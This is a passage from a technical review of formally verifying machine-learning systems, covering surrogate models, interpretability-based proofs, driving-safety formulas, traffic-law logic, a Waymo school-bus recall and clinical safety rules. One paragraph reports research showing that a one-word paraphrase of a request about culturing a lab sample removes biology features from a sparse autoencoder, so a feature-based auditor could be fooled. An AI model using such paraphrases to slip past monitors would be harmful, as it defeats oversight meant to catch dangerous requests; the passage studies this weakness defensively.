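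Disagreements can also be concentrated in the cases that matter most. *Evaluation of Embedded AI Through Model Difference Analysis* (Deé-Lukács, Földvári and Pataricza) compared a neural network with a decision tree at detecting faults in the air compressor unit of a metro train. The models agreed on 98.7% of 303,390 samples, but the network missed 90 of the 6,046 samples with real faults, and the tree caught all 90. A proof that the tree always raises the alarm under certain conditions might therefore not hold for the network.

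The researchers expected some disagreement in this case because they had trained the tree on the fault labels and repeatedly increased the weight of any faults it missed. As a result, the tree gave 5,015 false alarms, compared with the network's 1,326. They use the disagreements to decide which operating conditions engineers should examine, which seems a better use of an imperfect surrogate than trying to prove safety with it.

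Using a surrogate to prove that a network is safe requires a bound on the difference between their outputs that holds for every relevant input. Proving that bound means analysing the network as well as the surrogate, so the surrogate does not remove the need to verify a neural network. A verifier that can prove the bound could often check the specification φ on the network directly. The surrogate may still save work if there are many specifications, because one proof of the bound would work for all of them. It may also help people notice what they ought to specify.

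### Converting a network into an equivalent tree

For some small networks, ε can be zero. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) shows how to convert a network that chooses among a few actions into a tree that chooses the same action for every input. The network's neurons must be ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

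The method works because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. For inputs that make the same neurons output zero, every score the network computes is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The algorithm starts with all possible inputs, finds a neuron that is zero for some of them and positive for others, and splits the inputs into those two groups. It repeats this step in each group until no such neuron remains, then splits by which action has the highest score. A group in which the same action always has the highest score becomes a leaf. At each step, the algorithm uses linear programming to check whether any input can reach a proposed branch, and leaves out branches that none can reach.

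One small example is a network with two inputs and a single hidden neuron, which computes max(x₁, 0). The scores for its three actions are 0.001, 0 and the neuron's output. The network selects action 1 if x₁ is at most 0.001 and action 3 otherwise, with ties going to the lower-numbered action. It never selects action 2, which is much easier to see in the tree than in the network's weights.

Chang and colleagues tested whether the conversion speeds up verification on two standard control problems, CartPole and MountainCar. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They kept the network for use at run time and verified both the network and its tree with the same solver, which avoids Kohler and colleagues' objection that speed comparisons may reflect the software. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on MountainCar,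 over 200 time steps, and up to twice as fast on CartPole, over 25 steps.

Those times come from a method that analyses one or two steps at a time and encloses the possible states in a box after each stage. When Chang and colleagues put all the steps into one formula, verifying even a MountainCar network with one hidden neuron took more than the 60,000-second limit beyond 38 steps. Verification of the corresponding tree, which has three leaves, reached 64 steps. For CartPole, it did not get past 10 steps for any network or tree.

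All the conversions took less than a minute, but the networks were tiny, with at most a few dozen neurons per layer. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the size of the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the layers, but the number of inputs appears in the exponent. The trees grew faster for CartPole, which has four inputs, than for MountainCar, which has two, and a camera image has many thousands of inputs.

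The trees are also hard to read. Each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, so a person would have to picture many regions with slanted boundaries. The proof that the tree and the network are equivalent assumes exact arithmetic. Real computers round numbers, so the running network could choose a different action from the tree when an input is very close to a boundary. A careful safety proof would leave a small margin for this.

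### Extracting a program from a network

A short program can be easier to read than a tree with slanted boundaries. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that trains a neural network on a task and then writes a Python program that performs the same task. MIPS uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

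MIPS first searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right, then simplifies its weights without changing what it computes. It then looks for patterns in the hidden states. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS decoded as the four possible values of two bits, the output digit and the carry. After reducing the states to bits or whole numbers, MIPS can write the network's behaviour as a lookup table and search for the shortest formula that fits it.

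For binary addition, the resulting program uses the method children learn at school. It adds two digits and the carry, writes down one digit and carries the other. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones longer than any in the test set. They had to do some of this work by hand.

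Simplification makes the extracted programs much easier to read. When applied to a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, MIPS extracted one program full of constants, such as 198 and 483, that cancel out. With the full set of simplifications, it produced a program that stores five numbers and adds them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed, though that comparison is now dated. MIPS's success rate covers only tasks on which the network itself reached 100% accuracy, because Michaud and colleagues discarded the rest. The successes were also narrow. For example, MIPS extracted binary addition but failed on addition in bases 3 to 7.

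MIPS sometimes failed because the hidden states were too noisy, which left a few wrong entries in the lookup table. Other times it failed because the network stored information as continuous quantities, as one did when finding the most frequent number in a list. Speed, distance and blood glucose are also continuous. MIPS solved three of four tasks based on Newton's laws of motion, but their inputs were whole numbers.

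Max Tegmark, one of the developers, draws a much broader argument from the binary adder in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He thinks neural networks are excellent for learning but nobody has to run them afterwards. A network could learn a task, an automated system could extract what it had learned as code, and a verifier could prove that the code meets a specification written by people. The proof might be too long for anyone to read, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one. He mentions a proof checker written in 350 lines of Python.

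Because the program replaces the network, the argument doesn't need a bound on ε. The program doesn't have to match the network perfectly, as long as it meets its specification and is what runs. The argument is weaker when extended from addition to other tasks. Addition has a complete and uncontroversial specification, but nobody can write down the correct treatment for every patient. A verifier could prove that a dosing program stays within particular limits, such as a maximum dose, but testing would still be needed to assess how well it treated patients within those limits. It is also unclear whether short programs exist for tasks such as recognising a pedestrian.

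### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An explanation of a network can also help prove properties of the network itself. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such explanations to shorten proofs.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention layer, which sets how much attention each number in the list gets. The researchers studied the networks' weights and found a simple mechanism. The attention given to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each increase of one, so the largest number dominates, and the network copies it to the output.

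There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, so a computer can try them all. A proof that uses the mechanism can cover many lists at once. But the mechanism does not describe the weights perfectly, and the proof must assume that whatever it leaves unexplained has the worst possible effect.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
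| Analyse the network's three internal paths separately | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid further cases | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The networks' accuracy is the same in each row, and only the provable part changes. More faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was noise with no apparent structure. Each source of noise may be small in practice, but without information about how the sources combine, a proof has to assume the worst combination. With several components, the guarantee can become worthless. This is a concern for large networks, which have far more components.

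The guarantees also concern average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million lists. The method could instead score whether each output obeys a safety specification, but only a guarantee of exactly 100% would show that the network never violates it.

Later work has mostly used the method to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites follow-up studies by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, describes it as a way to test any explanation of a network's mechanism. A verifier takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. Testing explanations this way could be very useful to researchers, but it is a different goal from certifying a dosing system.

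### Circuits with provable guarantees

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for a particular behaviour. They usually look for one by removing components and checking on sample inputs that the output barely changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the circuit to stay close to the full network on every input in a continuous region. For a circuit C of a network G, the condition is

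‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the region,

which is the condition on ε from the insulin example with the circuit as the surrogate. To check it, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. An ordinary network verifier can then bound the difference between the outputs.

They tested the method on four image tasks: handwritten digits, small photographs, German traffic signs and runway images for guiding aircraft on the ground. Each circuit had to work for small changes to three images. In the table, "sampled" circuits passed checks on the images themselves, and "proved" circuits passed the verifier's check on the whole region of small changes around them. The sizes and times are averages.

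| Task | Components in network | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Proved circuit: size | Proved circuit: time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

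A filter here is a component that detects one kind of pattern across an image. All the proved circuits hold throughout the region by construction, and most are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Finding a sampled circuit took less than a second, while finding a proved one took far more computing time. The low percentages for sampled circuits are strong evidence that agreement on a few examples is a poor guide to agreement on nearby inputs.

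The proved circuits keep more of the network as the region grows. For digits, allowing changes five times as large raised the average circuit size from 15.8 to 28.8 of 31 neurons. Circuit size also depends on how components are removed. For the results in the table, Hadad and colleagues replaced each removed component's output with zero. When they instead required the circuit to work with any values those components could produce within a region, the average circuit for photographs kept 65.6 of the 72 filters.

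The tolerance δ is also large. For traffic signs, it allowed the circuit's score for the correct sign to differ from the network's by up to 5, and the condition placed no limit on the scores for other signs. The circuit and the network could therefore choose different signs. Carrying over a safety specification would also require bounds on the other scores, and a network that scores the correct sign far enough above the others that these differences can't change which sign scores highest. Even then, a list of 30 filters identifies which parts of the network matter but doesn't give a person a decision rule to follow.

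### Surrogates inside language models

Language models are far larger, and researchers commonly study them using surrogates for individual layers. A sparse autoencoder is a surrogate that reconstructs a layer's internal state from a small number of active features. A transcoder imitates the calculation that a block of neurons performs. People label the features with descriptions such as "cell biology" and use them to infer what the model is processing.

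In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examine how faithful these surrogates are when the wording of a sentence changes. They call a surrogate δ-equivalent to its layer on a set of internal states if, for every state in the set, the two outputs differ by at most δ in each coordinate. A transcoder's output is compared with the block's output, and an autoencoder's output with the original state. This is the earlier condition on ε, applied to one layer.

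Before verifying anything, they attacked surrogates for five openly available models: OpenAI's GPT-2, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and a small Qwen reasoning model released by DeepSeek. They compared the 20 most active features before and after the attack. With the mildest paraphrases, which replace one word with a synonym, the overlap in the worst layer ranged from 0.27 to 0.70, where 1 means identical sets. At 0.27, only eight or nine of the original features remain in the top 20. When another language model rewrote the whole sentence, the overlap ranged from 0.05, or about two features, to 0.38. GPT-2's autoencoder had the lowest overlap in both cases.

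One example was a request about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology. After an attack based on changing "someone" to "somebody", none of the four remained among the top eight. An auditor who relied on the features might have blocked the original request and allowed the altered one.

These attacks are somewhat stronger than paraphrasing. Ladner and Althoff record the internal states that the paraphrases produce, draw a box around them and search the box for the worst point, which may not correspond to any sentence a person could type. A proof covering the whole box would also cover the recorded paraphrases, but a failure somewhere in the box does not show that a real paraphrase would fool the auditor.

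A verifier found upper limits on δ, and attacks found lower ones. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the surrogates do become less faithful there, and the verifier's conservative estimates don't fully explain the rise in the upper limits. Retraining GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with the verifier's error estimate in the training objective made the proven bound about 90% tighter. It also made the surrogate sparser, with about 14 active features per input instead of 74.

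The median bound after retraining was still about 50, for boxes that typically extended only 0.7 in each direction. In a separate test with boxes extending just 0.01, retraining made the median bound worse, from 11 to 30. Only 2 to 3 of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box.

The underlying model may partly explain this last result. GPT-2 is itself fragile, since it changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the mildest paraphrases, and a faithful surrogate should change when the model does. A surrogate that always displayed the same harmless features would score perfectly on overlap but be useless. Overlap is therefore informative only alongside a small δ, and a low score alone doesn't show whether the instability comes from the surrogate or the model.

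Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, they would have to show that every state leaving one layer's box lands inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are still about five times too small for this. They also point out that a surrogate can match its layer closely and still lack a feature for something dangerous, so an auditor reading the features would miss it.

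## Writing down what counts as safe

The third of the seven assumptions is that the formula captures safety. The braking formula φ does not, because a tree that always brakes also satisfies it.

A verifier takes the formula as given. Checking whether the formula matches people's needs is a separate task, which engineers usually call validation. It depends on what happens on hospital wards and roads, and on what people will accept there.

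Suppose we add a second formula, ψ, which forbids braking when the gap d is more than 40 m longer than the stopping distance D(v). The tree that always brakes now fails, and so does the repaired tree, because its third branch brakes at gaps of up to 110 m. At 21 m/s the car needs 57.8 m to stop, so ψ forbids braking at gaps above 97.8 m, but the tree brakes at 105 m. If we split that branch at 25 m/s and lower the threshold to 78 m for the slower half, both formulas hold at every speed up to 30 m/s. We can calculate D(v) from mechanics, but someone has to choose the 40 m margin by deciding how much early braking other drivers should tolerate.

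### Four forms of specification

Most specifications in medicine and driving take one of four forms.

| Form | Clinical example | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outputs | The model never recommends more than 10 units of insulin at once. | The car always brakes when d ≤ D(v). |
| Monotonicity | If a patient's blood oxygen falls and nothing else changes, the alarm does not become less urgent. | If the car brakes at one gap, it also brakes at every smaller gap at the same speed. |
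| Rule over time | The dose of a blood-pressure drug never changes sharply from one dose to the next. | A car that has stopped for a school bus stays there until the bus turns off its signals. |
| Bound on probability | The chance that a patient's blood glucose falls below 70 mg/dL overnight is at most 1 in 1,000. | The chance of a fatal accident is at most one in a billion per hour of driving. |

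Monotonicity compares two outputs, whereas a limit on outputs concerns one at a time. To check monotonicity, a verifier takes two copies of the model, gives them inputs that differ in one variable, and looks for outputs in the wrong order. The requirement needs no thresholds, which helps when doctors agree on the direction of an effect but not on the numbers. The braking tree is monotone in the gap because each branch has a single threshold. Monotonicity is the wrong requirement for quantities that are dangerous at both extremes, such as blood pressure.

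A rule over time applies to a whole sequence of states and actions. To check a bound on probability, we also need to know how often each situation arises, so the same car might meet the bound on quiet roads but not in city traffic. The figure of one in a billion comes from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which puts the human rate at about one in a million per hour and assumes that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer.

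### A formula for keeping a safe distance

Section 545.062 of the Texas *Transportation Code* requires drivers to keep an "assured clear distance" from the vehicle ahead, so that they can stop safely given their speed, the traffic and road conditions. People can follow this rule as written, but verifying a model against it requires a numerical definition of a safe distance.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

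d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)²/(2·a_min) − v_f²/(2·a_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most a_acc while it responds and then brakes by at least a_min, and that the front car never brakes harder than a_max.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a_acc = 2 m/s², a_min = 6 m/s² and a_max = 8 m/s². The rear car may cover 21 m while it responds and another 40.3 m while it brakes. The front car covers 25 m before it stops. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 40.3 − 25 = 36.3 m.

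The proof that the rear car never hits the front car works by induction. A situation is dangerous if the gap is below d_min. The rear car then has ρ seconds to respond, after which it must brake at a rate of at least a_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped. Because of how d_min is defined, no collision can happen during this response. The response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary rear car, so the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment.

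The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than a_max. If it brakes at 10 m/s² in the example, the rear car needs 41.3 m. An infinite a_max would cover every case, but the rear car would then have to stay 61.3 m back, as if the front car were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values, possibly different ones for wet or icy roads.

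φ is a special case of this formula. If the obstacle is stationary and the car does not accelerate during the response time, d_min equals D(v). But if the car may still accelerate at 2 m/s² in that second, the distances at the top of the original tree's three speed bands rise to 23, 61.3 and 116.3 m. The repaired thresholds of 20, 54 and 110 m are all too low. The tree is the same as before, and a small change to the formula has turned a pass into three failures. The tree also has no input for the front car's speed, so it can satisfy RSS only by treating every car ahead as stationary.

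RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It cannot guarantee that the car is never in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it. This aim follows the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Other RSS formulas cover reckless cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and accidents that a car could avoid without causing another. For two cars approaching each other in one lane, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, and the car driving the wrong way must brake harder.

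*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified RSS, with separate safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and cars driving towards each other. It could treat the two cases separately because it assumed that a car must stop completely before changing direction.

### Traffic law in temporal logic

Many traffic rules concern the order in which things happen. Temporal logic can express these rules because it adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G p means p is true at every moment from now on, and F p means p is true now or at some later moment. The formula p W r means p stays true until r becomes true, or forever if r never does.

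Some variants of temporal logic can express numerical limits. Metric temporal logic can set deadlines, such as "within three seconds". Signal temporal logic compares measured quantities with thresholds, so it can be used to calculate how close a car came to breaking a rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) treats this as an advantage over a yes-or-no answer. In the RSS example, a gap of 40 m satisfies the rule with 3.7 m to spare.

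*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to formalise traffic law. Rizaldi and colleagues, and later Linker and colleagues, encoded parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. Maierhofer and colleagues translated German motorway rules into metric temporal logic by extracting the rules, making them concrete, defining the basic facts and assembling the formulas. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites later work that formalises rules for intersections and for ships.

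Experts did most of this translation by hand. Making a rule concrete probably requires more legal judgement than the other steps, because someone has to replace a phrase such as "assured clear distance" with numbers that the legislature did not specify.

### Do not pass a stopped school bus

Section 545.066 of the Texas code seems easier to formalise. A driver who approaches a school bus from either direction must stop before reaching it if the bus has stopped on the highway to pick up or drop off a student and is operating its visual signal. The driver may not proceed until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals to go, or the visual signal stops. A simple version of this in temporal logic is

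G ((approach ∧ signal ∧ ¬exception) → (¬pass W release)),

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". In words, whenever a car approaches such a bus with its signal on and no exception applies, the car does not pass until one of the three releasing events happens.

The formula depends on many facts:

- whether the vehicle is a school bus, and whether it has stopped for a student or for some other reason;
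- whether its signal is on;
- whether the bus has moved off or its driver has waved the car on;
- whether an exception applies, for example because the bus is on a separate roadway.

Each of these needs a definition. Under Texas law, for instance, a left-turn lane does not make two roadways separate. The red lights flash, so a definition that counts the signal as off whenever the lights are dark would let the car pass between flashes. The formula also omits the law's requirement to stop. A car that rolls slowly towards the bus and reaches it just as the signal turns off satisfies the formula.

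The formula can even be impossible to satisfy. At 35 mph, the car in the braking example needs about 36 m to stop. If the bus turns on its signal when the car is 20 m away, the car will break the rule however hard it brakes. Section 545.066 has no exception for this, so the specification needs either an exception or an additional rule requiring cars to slow down near buses that might stop.

Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly broken this law, and in December 2025 the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the cause. The cars have features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. The software then classified some cars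 that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and they drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. It updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before it formally decided on a recall. On 24 November an official at the agency emailed Waymo to ask about a letter from the Austin school district. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), as the email is titled, mentions 19 documented incidents.

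The violations continued after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A car that followed the formula perfectly would also have passed the bus if it had relied on that answer.

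In November 2026 the road safety agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the December recall had fixed the problem. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then proceeded while a student was crossing the street.

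When Waymo announced the recall, its safety chief said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Even if that is right, cars with a low average injury rate can still break a specific rule that protects children.

### When rules conflict

The recall describes a conflict between two sensible rules. A car should stay stopped for a school bus that is loading children, and it should not hold up buses. Waymo's remedy in effect ranks them, because the updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped.

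Rulebooks make such rankings explicit by giving each rule a priority. A planner can apply them lexicographically, comparing its options on the most important rule first and using lower rules only to break ties. Suppose a car can either pass a bus illegally or wait behind it for 20 seconds, holding up other buses. If the rule against passing ranks above the rule against holding up buses, the car waits, even if the delay is ten minutes. A planner that adds up weighted penalties might pass the bus if the delay were long enough.

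Strict ranking can also give bad results. If a car's rules rank "never cross a solid white line" above "never block the road", the car may wait indefinitely behind a broken-down lorry. The law handles many such cases with exceptions. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes using defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which a specific rule can override a more general one.

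A solver can look for conflicts before anyone trains a model, by searching for a situation in which no action satisfies every rule. Another option is to choose rules that cannot conflict. In the simplest form of RSS, a car works out the highest acceleration it may use with respect to each other car and takes the lowest of these limits, which satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the rules could conflict if a car also had to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, because it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front.

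When rules are ranked, a proof has to show that the car breaks a rule only when it must do so to obey a more important one. It can't show that the car always obeys every rule, because no system can satisfy two rules when they conflict.

### Four hazards in treating sepsis

Medicine has few rules as definite as the school-bus law. For example, doctors treat sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure, with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but experts have not agreed on the right doses. The AI Clinician learned to recommend doses from hospital records through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes.

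Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazards. They then counted unsafe decisions at 984,269 points in a database of intensive care patients. In the table, blood pressure means the average pressure in the arteries. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid a patient has.

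| Unsafe decision | Condition of the patient | Times the condition arose | Times clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | Blood pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B: maximum vasopressor dose, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | Blood pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C: no fluid | Blood pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 mmHg | 661 | 356 (54%) |
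| D: maximum fluid dose, above 240 mL per hour | Blood pressure at least 75 and central venous pressure at least 15 mmHg, with more than 10 L of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Each row limits outputs and would apply equally well to a decision tree. Clinicians made at least one of the four unsafe decisions at 21,489 points, or 2.2% of the total. The original AI Clinician did so at 20,079. After Festor and colleagues retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, the number fell to 18,929, or 1.9%.

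This is 12% better than the clinicians but still far from satisfying the specification. A penalty makes the model less likely to choose unsafe decisions but doesn't rule them out, so the retrained system would still fail verification. A separate check on the output, like the one suggested earlier for the hospital alarm, could block all four decisions for every input.

It is less clear that a hospital should want such a check. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated in more than half of the cases that fit scenario A. They may often have been wrong, through lack of time or resources, but the formula may also have been wrong. The untreated patients tended to be less sick in other respects, so their doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors were withdrawing treatment, but they think some remained. In scenario B, some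 patients with brain injuries may need high blood pressure. There is also no agreed threshold for low or high pressure, so the researchers repeated their comparison at a range of values.

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) describes a systematic way to find hazards. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers went through each step of treatment and asked what would happen if someone omitted it, did it unnecessarily, did it late or did it incorrectly. They identified six hazards for vasopressors, including a sudden change of dose. The effect of a common vasopressor changes within minutes, so a sharp drop in dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm.

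One study counted a change of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min between consecutive doses as hazardous. Clinicians had made such a change for 3% of the 2,160 test patients. An existing reinforcement-learning policy would have done so for 35%, and a modified version for 8%. The written requirement was only that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice", and it is debatable whether 8% is close to 3%. An absolute limit on the change would be easier to verify, but it would forbid some changes that clinicians made.

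The team listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change, and only five concerned the design and training of the model. Others included a kinked line, a failed pump and a nurse's calculation error. Even a perfect proof about the model's recommendations would not remove these other causes.

### Checking clinical rules on a benchmark

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) introduces CIV-Bench, a collection of 832 synthetic sets of clinical rules, each with a safety property to check. Some properties concern a single visit, such as never recommending two drugs that are dangerous together. Others span several visits, such as keeping a patient's documented need for housing on the list until someone deals with it. 612 of the rule sets violate their property, and the other 220 satisfy it.

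The researchers compared a solver for formulas containing both logic and numbers with two language models and with 1,000 random tests per rule set.

| Method | Violations found, of 612 | False alarms, of 220 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 | 0 | 0.003 s |
| GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 | 5.9 s |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 602 | 11 | 30.2 s |
| Random testing | 569 | 0 | 0.004 s |

Random testing missed 43 violations, mostly those that require a specific sequence of visits. In one case, faulty rules marked a patient's social need as closed after several visits even though nobody had addressed it. Three physicians examined 30 of the rule sets, and by majority vote they found 16 of 20 violations. They did worst when a violation required six conditions at once, finding one in four.

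GPT-5.5 did as well as the solver, so the solver's advantage here is that it provides a proof when it finds no violation. That proof depends on the solver's software being correct. For a short time during the study, the verifier reported "holds" when it had actually timed out, until the researchers found and fixed the bug.

They also encoded parts of three published guidelines and proved that each encoding met its safety property. Then they planted realistic copying errors, and the solver found a patient whom each error would harm:

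- The guideline for infants with fever says not to send home a baby with a high count of certain white blood cells. With that criterion missing, the rules discharged a 22-day-old with a high count.
- Pregnant patients need urgent treatment if their systolic blood pressure is at least 160 or their diastolic pressure is at least 110. With "and" in place of "or", the rules left a patient with only one high reading untreated.
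- Stroke patients should not receive the clot-dissolving drug alteplase if their blood pressure is at least 185/110. With the diastolic limit missing, the rules recommended it to a patient whose diastolic pressure was too high.

This would be a useful check for a hospital that puts guidelines into software, but CIV-Bench is a toy benchmark. Its inputs are yes/no values, ordered categories and whole numbers within fixed ranges, so it leaves out continuous doses, exact time intervals and doctors' free-text notes. Its rule sets are also small enough that the researchers established the right answers by exhaustive search, and the solver would take longer on larger ones.

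The larger gap is that the benchmark does not test whether its safety properties are medically sound. A physician on the team wrote them, and the study describes them as illustrative. Real rules against combining drugs often have exceptions, and a patient's stated preference may not apply in an emergency. The benchmark treats each property as correct, so its results show only whether rule sets satisfy those properties.

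### Can language models write the formulas?

Large specifications are expensive if experts have to translate every rule by hand, so researchers have tried to automate the translation with language models. TR2MTL, for example, uses one to turn traffic rules into metric temporal logic, and a person checks the results. Zin and colleagues say TR2MTL was highly accurate on a curated set of rules.

Zin and colleagues tried to automate the translation by having GPT-4.1 turn 20 traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. German courts had derived all 20 rules from a single road marking, the solid white line. With 19 worked examples, the model translated 12 rules correctly. When the researchers first rewrote the rules in simplified, more logical English, it got 11 right. The best result was 15, from a prompt that had the model identify who must do what, then describe the scene on the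 road, and only then write the rule.

These are small differences on a small set of rules, and GPT-4.1 was already an old model. The errors are still worth understanding. One rule forbids drivers from using the oncoming lane to overtake on a road with a solid white line. A careless translation could forbid all overtaking, even where there is room to overtake within the same lane. That translation would run without an error message, and a verifier could prove that a car obeys it.

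In their survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) find the same weakness elsewhere. Language models' translations into a formal planning language are usually well formed, but on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. They warn that this gap creates false assurance. They also rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, because each is based on one or two studies. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to other models or tasks.

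The pregnancy guideline shows how verification could give a hospital false assurance. Suppose a language model writes both the treatment rules and the safety property, and mistakenly writes "and" instead of "or" in both. The verifier will then report that the rules satisfy the property, because neither covers a patient with only one high reading. Having different people or systems write the rules and the property would help, as long as they don't make the same mistake.

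Another safeguard is to test the formula itself. A solver can generate situations that the formula allows and situations that it forbids, and an expert can check whether each is classified correctly. A doctor who saw that the formula allowed a patient with a blood pressure of 170/95 to go untreated would notice the error without reading any logic. These tests can miss faults, but experts only have to judge cases, which they do every day.

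### Whether partial specifications are enough

Some people object that this approach is hopeless because nobody can write a formula for harm. Harm depends on a patient's values, on side effects that appear years later and on situations nobody has imagined.

The usual reply is that a specification doesn't have to be complete to be useful. A rule can forbid giving alteplase to a patient with bleeding in the brain without a general definition of harm. Waymo's recall supports this reply, because the hazard was well known and the law had described it in detail. If Waymo had been able to verify its planning software against the school-bus formula, it would have found the fault that led to the recall before the release, although verification would not have corrected the remote assistant's wrong answer in January.

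The reply is weaker where a hazard has many legitimate exceptions. When the rule about untreated low blood pressure applied, more than half of clinicians' decisions conflicted with it. Enforcing it strictly would prevent some neglect but probably also cause some unnecessary treatment. Festor and colleagues also name hazards they did not formalise, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

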